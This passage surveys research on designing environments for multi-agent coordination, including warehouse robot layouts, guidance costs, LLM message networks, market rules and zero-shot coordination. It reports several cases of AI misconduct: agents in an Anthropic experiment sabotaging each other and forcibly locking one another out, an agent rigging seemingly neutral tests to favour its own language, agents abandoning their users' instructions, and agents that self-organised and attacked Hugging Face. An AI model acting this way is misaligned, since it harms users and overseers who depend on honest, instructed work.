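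Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, searched for better places to put the shelves. Warehouses usually have shelves in rectangular blocks, which help people find goods but make little difference to robots. One of their search algorithms, MAP-Elites, starts from random layouts and keeps an archive of the best ones. It sorts them by the number of separate groups of shelves and the average distance between goals, and keeps one layout of each kind. It then repeats these steps:

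1. Pick 50 layouts from the archive and change one or more random tiles in each.
2. Repair each layout with as few changes as possible, so that it has the right number of shelves and robots can reach all of them.
3. Simulate each layout five times and average the throughput.
4. Add a layout to the archive if it beats the stored layout of the same kind.

The search stopped after simulating 10,000 layouts. Repairing a layout could take two minutes and evaluating it ten, so the researchers also tried a version called DSAGE, which uses a neural network to predict how well each layout will do and simulates only the promising ones.

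The largest warehouse measured 36 by 33 tiles and had 240 shelves and 200 robots. With the usual layout, it became congested in all ten test simulations, meaning that more than half the robots were waiting at the same time step. With the best computed layouts, it never became congested and had a throughput of 6.3. The planner could handle fewer than 150 robots with the usual layout and more than 300 with a computed one.

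This contrast partly reflects the number of robots used in the comparison, which was set by adding robots to the usual layout until its throughput dropped sharply. With few robots, the usual and computed layouts did about equally well. A smaller warehouse gives a better idea of the gain when neither layout fails. With 88 robots and a different planner, DPP, the computed layout raised throughput there from 4.36 to 5.06, or 16%. A better layout can't always make up for too little space. When robots occupied 48% of the free tiles in another small warehouse, the best layout from MAP-Elites still became congested in 20% of simulations and the best from DSAGE in 70%.

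Searching tile by tile becomes impractical on larger floors. The storage area of the 36-by-33 warehouse alone has $3^{1056}$ possible arrangements before the repair rules exclude any. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues therefore searched for a rule that builds a layout in *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (2023). The rule is a small neural network that computes what a tile should become from its current state and its neighbours. Applying it 50 times to a starting grid produces a small layout, and applying it 200 times to a bigger grid produces a large layout with similar patterns.

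The researchers trained these rules on small floors and tested them on one of 101 by 102 tiles. With 1,400 robots, the best rule's layout avoided congestion in 90% of simulations, while the human-designed layout always became congested. They had again deliberately chosen a number of robots that the human-designed layout couldn't handle but theirs could.

### Making some directions costlier

An operator can also redirect robots without moving any shelves. A guidance graph assigns a weight to each move between neighbouring tiles, with a separate weight for each direction, and a weight to waiting. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total weight instead of the shortest one. Suppose a robot can go west through an aisle in 10 moves or take a detour of 14. If every move has a weight of 1, it uses the aisle. Raising the weight of westward moves in the aisle to 2 brings the aisle's total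 to 20, so the robot takes the detour. Robots going east still use the aisle, and fewer of them meet another robot head-on.

*Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) computes these costs with an algorithm called CMA-ES. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm draws 100 sets of costs from a probability distribution, simulates each set five times, and shifts the distribution towards the best 50. This takes 50,000 simulations in total.

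The table shows throughput for three planners. Crisscross is a common hand-designed pattern in which the preferred direction alternates between neighbouring rows and columns.

| Floor and planner | Robots | No guidance | Crisscross | Computed by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, PIBT | 400 | 5.22 | 6.65 | 7.64 |
| Warehouse, RHCR | 220 | Always congested | 5.59 | 6.58 |
| Small warehouse, DPP | 88 | 4.34 | 4.76 | 5.17 |
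| Empty floor, PIBT | 1,000 | 19.48 | 23.84 | 24.04 |

In the first row, the computed costs raised throughput by 46% over no guidance, but by only 15% over crisscross. Across the four rows, the gain over crisscross ranged from 1% to 18%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible traffic directions, which a person can design without a search.

Guidance can also partly make up for a simpler planner. RHCR plans ahead for all the robots together, while PIBT resolves conflicts with quick rules as they arise. With 150 robots, the most RHCR could always handle without guidance, PIBT's throughput was 24% lower than RHCR's. Computed guidance reduced the gap to about 4%. A PIBT simulation still took less than a second to compute, compared with 87 seconds for RHCR.

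Changing the costs may help about as much as moving the shelves. With RHCR on floors of the same size and with the same number of shelves, guidance gave a throughput of 6.58 with 220 robots, and the best new layout gave 6.30 with 200. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of robots and simulation lengths.

Later work made guidance both more flexible and stricter. *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) describes a method that updates the costs in response to current traffic, and reports higher throughput for two planners across four maps. But these updates can slow planning. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind made PIBT 2 to 10 times slower.

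Edge weights alone can't stop a robot from going against the traffic if every other path has a higher total weight. *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also choosing which links should be strictly one-way. A one-way link prevents head-on meetings on that link, but it can force long detours, and a poor choice of directions could make some tiles unreachable.

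### Moving obstacles

Gao and Prorok (2022), in *Environment Optimization for Multi-Agent Navigation*, studied robots that move freely through a space whose obstacles can be rearranged. They proved that some arrangement lets every robot reach its destination without a collision if the free area outside the start and destination zones is at least

$$2nd\hat{r},$$

where $n$ is the number of robots, $d$ is the greatest distance between the two zones and $\hat{r}$ is the radius of the largest robot. Each robot needs a corridor no longer than $d$ and $2\hat{r}$ wide, and the formula adds up $n$ such corridors. For example, four robots with a radius of 0.25 metres and a greatest distance of 20 metres need at most 40 square metres. The proof assumes that the robots start far enough apart and that a designer can reshape the obstacles freely while keeping their total area the same.

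Gao and Prorok used reinforcement learning to find good arrangements, with a program that tries many ways of moving the obstacles and learns from the results. They kept the robots' planner the same. On an 8-by-8 grid with four robots, the learned arrangements did better than those produced by a simple rule that moved obstacles out of the robots' shortest paths. In another test, where obstacles moved while the robots were travelling, adding a penalty for moving obstacles halved the distance the obstacles moved and made the robots only slightly slower. A designer can account for the cost of changing a floor in the same way, by subtracting it from $J$.

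In a later study, *Co-Optimization of Environment and Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Navigation*, Gao, Yang and Prorok (2024) alternated between improving the layout and training the robots in it. This may find a better combination of layout and policy, but makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the layout.

Their results also suggest that an obstacle can help robots avoid each other. When two pairs of robots had mirror-image tasks, the program produced an asymmetric layout that gave them different paths. This layout removed the kind of symmetry that caused the dining philosophers to reach for the same forks. When robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side, an obstacle in the middle could work like a roundabout. If it was too small, the robots still headed for the same point, and if it was too large, it took up space they needed.

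### Searching for a message network

Ten language-model agents have 90 possible one-way links between them, so they can be connected in $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, different networks. Liu and colleagues' study of failures in different networks, described earlier, lists several programs that automate part of choosing one. GPTSwarm optimises the network's nodes and links, while AgentPrune removes redundant links. DyLAN changes which agents take part for each question. MaAS searches for a team's architecture, and AFlow searches for its workflow. If such a program also changes an agent's instructions, any gain comes partly from changing the agent rather than the network.

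A designer can search for links with a policy gradient, a standard method from reinforcement learning. A simple version works like this:

1. Give each possible link $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being in the network, starting at 1/2.
2. Draw a network at random from these probabilities. Let $a_i$ be 1 if link $i$ is included and 0 if it is not.
3. Run the team on a set of practice tasks and calculate its score $R$.
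4. Compare $R$ with $b$, the average score of earlier networks.
5. Adjust every link by the rule $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta(R-b)(a_i-p_i)$, where $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
6. Repeat, then keep the links with high probabilities.

Suppose the average score is 60% and a new network scores 70%. With $\eta = 2$, the probability of each included link rises from 0.5 to about 0.525, and that of each omitted link falls to about 0.475. The algorithm raises the probability of every included link because the score doesn't show which ones caused the improvement. Over many trials, useful links should appear more often in good networks than useless ones.

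Chance can easily hide these differences. If a team solves 60% of tasks on average, its score on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is more than the improvement in the example. Chance can also mislead a designer who keeps the best of 100 networks. If every network solved 60% of tasks on average, the best score on 20 tasks would probably be about 85%, and the designer would need to test that network on new tasks to find out that it was no better than the rest. In the warehouse study, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the best layouts in new and longer simulations.

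### Accuracy, tokens and coordination

A search for a message network can aim for more accurate answers, fewer tokens or both. Suppose one network solves 72% of tasks using 20,000 tokens per task, and another solves 70% using 10,000. If the combined score subtracts one percentage point for every 10,000 tokens, the first network scores 70 and the second 69. If it subtracts three points, the first scores 66 and the second 67. The second network then ranks higher only because it uses fewer tokens, so comparisons should report accuracy and token use alongside the combined score.

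Neither token savings nor accuracy measures coordination failures directly. Removing links may save tokens even if the agents ignore the remaining messages as often as before, and accuracy may rise because one agent happens to be good at the practice tasks. In Cemri and colleagues' trials, failure counts and accuracy diverged, so one can't be used to measure the other. Coordination failures are easier to measure in warehouse research, where researchers can count how many robots are waiting.

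Liu and colleagues describe work on message networks mainly in terms of task performance and efficiency. In their own study, they count types of failure but do not test whether a computed network reduces them. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks, first with the original network and then with the computed one, and compare how often they withheld information, ignored messages or duplicated work.

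Some failures would remain whatever links the search chose, because an agent can fail to act on a message it already has access to. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, agents were building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer requested support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request in a shared pool of messages but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

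A search could include failure counts in its score if a program could label failures cheaply and accurately. Liu and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 runs from the same system with their method, which uses a small model, would cost about 6% as much as labelling them with GPT-5.4. But neither model labelled failures accurately in their tests, so a search might find networks whose failures the program misses rather than networks with fewer failures.

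### When the agents or tasks change

Searching takes a lot of computing. The search for a 36-by-33 warehouse layout took up to 24 hours on a 64-core machine, and the searches for guidance costs took between 1.2 and 55 hours on a computing cluster. This may be worthwhile for a warehouse that runs for years. A language-model team has to perform enough tasks to save as many tokens as the search used. For example, a search that tries 100 networks on 20 tasks each, at 20,000 tokens per task, uses 40 million tokens. If the resulting network saves 5,000 tokens per task, the team has to perform 8,000 tasks to save that many.

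A computed design may also suit only the agents used in the search. In the layout study, designs optimised for many robots gave no advantage with few robots, where designs optimised for smaller numbers did better. Zhang and colleagues also computed separate guidance costs for each planner, so their main results don't show how well costs computed for one planner work with another. A designer who changes the language model may likewise need to search for a new network. In the MA-Crafter game described earlier, a leader helped six Llama agents but made six GPT-5.4 agents do much worse.

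The tasks can also change. Most of the warehouse simulations spread goals evenly at random, whereas real orders may suddenly concentrate on one side of the building. A rule that generates designs can adapt to some changes with less computation than a new search. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to convert traffic counts into new guidance costs. After training on one warehouse, it also worked on larger ones with a similar layout, up to 93 by 91 tiles, and beat the hand-designed patterns at every size. These results don't show whether it can handle a different kind of layout or a new pattern of orders.

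A designer who expects such changes can score each candidate by its average performance over several conditions:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(e, \pi_k(e)),$$

where each $k$ is a combination of agents and tasks. The result may be slightly worse for any one combination but more reliable across all of them. The cost grows with $K$, because the designer has to work out the agents' response separately for each combination. With three planners and four patterns of orders, a search that took 24 hours would take about 12 days on the same machine.

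## How much depends on the environment and how much on the model

A communication network computed for one language model may work poorly for the next, and a better model may not need it. Researchers disagree about whether coordination will come mainly from better agents or from the rules and records around them.

### The case for training the agents

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, predicts that fixed arrangements of agents will soon disappear. Its main example is Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents. The prompt specified the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI compares these instructions to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people added to their questions until developers trained models to reason without it.

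The best argument for this view is that an agent can read the task before deciding how many helpers it needs and what each should do, whereas a designer has to choose the roles before seeing the task. In PlanCraft, for example, an agent that had read the task could have chosen not to divide it.

Part of the forecast came true in about a year. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that earlier models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

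Agents still lose some efficiency when they work together. If $N$ agents finish a job $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, then $\lambda = 1$ means they waste no effort. Understanding AI cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten agents would then be three to five times as fast as one, and a hundred would be 10 to 25 times as fast. Ord notes that economists' estimates for human teams are similar. Some of this loss comes from work that can't be divided, so training can't remove all of it.

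### The case for changing the world they share

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Fewer captains may turn back the next day. Better training for the ninety would not help, because they already behaved well and lost money by doing so. A developer can train only its own agents, which will meet others that follow different values or none. Bariach and Law still consider training essential, but they want equal investment in the conditions and incentives that agents face.

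Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion from its experiments. It points out that courts, markets and peer review work by changing incentives, so that someone who misleads others is more likely to be caught and penalized, rather than by making people better judges of the truth. Agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Anthropic therefore calls for new "social computing systems" and for environments that put social pressure on agents, as evolution did on people. The second request may instead support the view that more depends on the model, because if developers use such environments to train models, they are changing the agents.

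Agents that cooperate well can also do more damage. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organized themselves into teams without being told to, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) adds that a few platforms may come to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's forecast covers the next year or two and mostly concerns agents from one provider or working for one user. Epoch AI considers the outcome much less certain when agents come from different companies and have competing interests, the case that worries Bariach and Law. Hammond and colleagues similarly predict that miscoordination will fade as models improve, but that conflict may not.

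### Crossing models with environments

Running the same agents in several environments shows how much the environment matters for those agents, and running several models in one environment shows how much the model matters there. The model's effect can depend on the environment. In Rehm's lake with plenty of fish and no laws, groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all five runs, while Sonnet 4.5 groups lasted the full 12 rounds in three of five runs and GPT-5.4 Nano groups in four. But in the lake that could feed only four of the five agents, no group of any model kept everyone alive without laws.

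To find out how the two combine, an experimenter has to test every model in every environment. The average score of model $m$ in environment $e$ can then be split into four parts:

$$\bar{y}_{me} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_e + \gamma_{me}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_e$ is the same difference for the environment. The interaction $\gamma_{me}$ is how much better or worse this pairing did than the model and environment averages predict.

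Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran such a test with a small market. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result was three trades with a total gain of 120. The values, costs and general instructions stayed the same, and only the rules of trading changed:

- Call market: everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
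- Posted offers: sellers name prices, and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- Posted bids: buyers name prices, and each seller accepts one or passes.
- Continuous double auction: agents arrive in random order and can accept an existing offer, make one or pass.
- Bilateral bargaining: a program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the bid is at least the asking price.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that each group achieved, averaged over ten markets of five periods each.

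| Model | Call market | Double auction | Posted offers | Posted bids | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 80.4 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 35.2 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 33.2 |

The averages for the five sets of rules range from 56% to 89%, and those for the four models from 57% to 81%. The formula attributes about 32% of the variation in the 20 individual scores to the rules, 22% to the model and 46% to the interaction, which here also includes chance. The most extreme case is Gemini in the double auction, which scored 35% when the averages predict about 70%.

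These shares apply only to the models and rules tested. Without Gemini, the rules account for 59% of the variation, the model for 33% and the interaction between them for 8%. A single experiment therefore can't establish how much coordination depends on the environment in general. The shares can also change with the task. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tested combinations of models and harnesses on medical tasks, found that the model's share of the variation averaged 57.5% but ranged from 36% to 73% across four sets of tasks. These tasks did not test coordination.

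Leaving out models that always fail has a similar effect. In a simulation of governments, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) found that the form of government affected corruption more than the choice of model did. That finding excludes models such as Qwen3.5-4B, whose governments became corrupt under every system.

Theory can sometimes show how much of a loss the rules make unavoidable. In bilateral bargaining, even agents that stated their true values and costs would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average, because random pairing often joins the wrong buyer and seller. GPT-5 fell short of the full gain by 43 percentage points. About 16 of those came from the pairing rule, and a better model could have recovered only the other 27. In the call market, truthful agents would achieve 100%.

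A test of models and environments has to hold instructions constant, because instructions have their own effect on the results. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) varied the personas of agents in a climate policy game and whether the agents could see the payoffs. The wording of the prompt had more effect than the payoffs, and changing one either-or choice in the setup shifted how often the agents reached a given outcome by up to 90 percentage points.

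### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested several models in a situation, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, where agents could not all follow their instructions. Three agents running the same model each had a virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Anthropic told each agent to migrate the backend to a different language and did not mention the other agents. It ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

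With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: one agent forcibly shut the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

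This is strong evidence that the model matters, because the machines, instructions and time limit were the same and the difference is far too large to be chance. It doesn't show which quality of the model caused the difference. Anthropic doubts that it was capability alone, since agents running its Mythos models often shut the others out before making peace. Being more capable also let them use force sooner.

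A truce ended the fighting but did not always serve the users. Some agents cleaned up what they had done, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, which is probably what the users would have wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions. All of these count as truces in the 98% figure. All three agents were copies of one model, so the result may not hold when an agent meets an agent that another company trained to win.

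Anthropic did not try changing the environment, though several remedies would be easy to test. Without their administrator rights, no agent could have locked the others out, although they might still have overwritten each other's versions. A notice on the shared machine listing the three assignments could have kept the agents from mistaking a conflicting instruction for hostility. A coordinator that received all three requests would have seen the conflict before starting work.

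Testing each of these changes with each model would show whether a safer environment can make up for a weaker model. If Sonnet 4.6 agents nearly always settled peacefully once they could read the notice, much of Mythos 5's advantage would come from working out what the notice says. Mythos 5's own truce rate could rise by only two percentage points, so the test would also have to measure the damage and lost time before each truce.

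### Coordinating with a stranger

Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner that somebody else developed, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. Hayler and colleagues studied it in nine small games, including the cat and dog game described earlier. They counted a failure whenever the pair's joint score was at or below a low threshold set for each game. They also tested adding a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition (CFD), to each agent's prompt. The CFD instructs the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as "light on means cat", or on roles that the two agents could just as well swap. The game stays the same, so this is an agent intervention.

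The table shows the failure rates, in percent, for pairs of identical agents over 50 or 100 episodes.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with CFD | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions: a similar signalling game over ten rounds | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| The same, with the sender unable to see its signal | 8 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tiny Hanabi: a card game with one best joint strategy | 23 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
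| Tiny Hanabi Fixed: two equally good strategies and a safe option | 21 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
| Brittle Bridge: a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it | 14 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel: two agents swap ends | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix Game: each agent picks one side of a grid | 34 | 3 | 22 | 16 |
| Permuted Levers: both must pick the same lever | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On average, the CFD reduced Grok's failure rate from 18% to 5% and GPT-5.2's from 12% to 7%. Hayler and colleagues note that it has more effect on smaller models but did not test why. Grok probably improved more partly because it had more room to improve. In Cat and Dog, its failure rate fell from 53% to zero, while GPT-5.2's fell from 9% to zero. This game accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between their total improvements. Room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because in Tiny Hanabi Fixed the two models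 started with the same failure rate and Grok still improved more. GPT-5.2 may have understood the text differently or given it less weight.

The CFD also did harm that doesn't show in the failure rates. In Ad Hoc Conventions, agents can spend the first rounds establishing a code and score highly in the rest. With the CFD, they took the safe option in every round, and their scores fell from 96 to 50 for Grok and from 83 to 50 for GPT-5.2. Because 50 is just above the failure threshold of 49.5, the table records this as an improvement. In Brittle Bridge, the agents need different roles, and with the CFD each sometimes waited for the other to go first. A designer could avoid this by numbering the agents and letting number 1 cross first, but Hayler and colleagues did not test such a change to the environment.

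More capable models did not reliably do better. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show its partner the animal, the safest choice, in only 6% to 11% of cases, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 did so in 0% of cases with little reasoning and 74% with a lot. More capable models may therefore coordinate worse with strangers if they become more confident that a partner will interpret a signal as they do.

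### Whether a remedy survives a change of model

In Chupilkin's market, a remedy that helps one model can hurt another. Replacing bilateral bargaining with a call market raises the score with all four models, by 41 points with GPT-5 and by 19 to 38 points with the other three. Replacing it with a continuous double auction raises GPT-5's score by 32 points and also helps GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet, but it lowers Gemini's score by 46 points.

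A reasonable explanation is that agents in a call market only have to state a price, and a program does the matching. In a double auction, each agent has to judge whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one, and models differ in how well they judge this. If this is right, remedies that leave less of the coordination to the agents should transfer better across models.

Other results fit this only roughly. Taking turns did not help Claude Opus 4.5 with the dining philosophers problem, because the program set only the order of moves, and the agents still chose the moves themselves. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) compared seven ways of organizing a team, each modelled on a historical political system. Within a single model, the best and worst structures differed by more than 57 percentage points, but the ranking changed with the model and the task.

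Instructions can also transfer between models. The stricter booking rules at the clinic helped both Claude models. When Hayler and colleagues paired four models with one another in Cat and Dog, the CFD produced the safe score of 5 in all 80 games, compared with an average of about 3.3 without it. They also had a program search for a better CFD using only Grok 4.1 Fast, and the resulting text brought modest gains when different models played together. But Cat and Dog has one obvious safe choice, and the program had used that game in its search.

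A designer can measure transfer directly. If $e_A$ is the environment that works best for model A, the loss from using it with model B is

$$\max_e W(\pi_B, e) - W(\pi_B, e_A).$$

In Chupilkin's data, the best rules for GPT-5 are also the best for GPT-5 mini and Gemini, but with Claude Sonnet they do about 18 points worse than the best rules for that model. The best rules for Claude Sonnet do 9 points worse than the best available with GPT-5 and 65 points worse with Gemini. Companies replace their models every few months, so a remedy that is slightly worse today but stays close to the best across several models may be the better choice. All four models in this test date from 2025, and nobody knows whether the rules would rank in the same order with their successors.

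### Evidence from systems in use

The controlled comparisons all come from simulations, benchmarks and staged tasks. The accounts by Cursor and Carlini describe real projects but have no comparison group. Hayler and colleagues mention a 2024 video in which two driverless Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each keeps trying to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually go first. Narrow Tunnel, the game that imitates this stand-off, was one of the few in which the language models almost never failed, so a staged task may miss failures that happen on real roads.

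*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared 4,020 AI agents on MoltBook, a live platform where agents post, with 15,188 users of PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board. The meaning of what an individual agent wrote varied nearly six times as much over time as a PTT user's did. The paper suggests that taking part in the platform does not lastingly change the model behind an agent. If so, agents would not absorb a community's norms as people do, and would need to be given a rule again each time they act. But the study measured language and did not test any remedy for coordination failures.

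A company with many teams of agents could run the missing experiment. For example, it could block merges of changes based on out-of-date files in a randomly chosen half of its repositories, then compare how much finished work each half produced. If it upgraded the model during the trial, it would have to upgrade both halves on the same day. It could then compare the rule's benefit before and after the upgrade to see whether the rule still helped with the new model.
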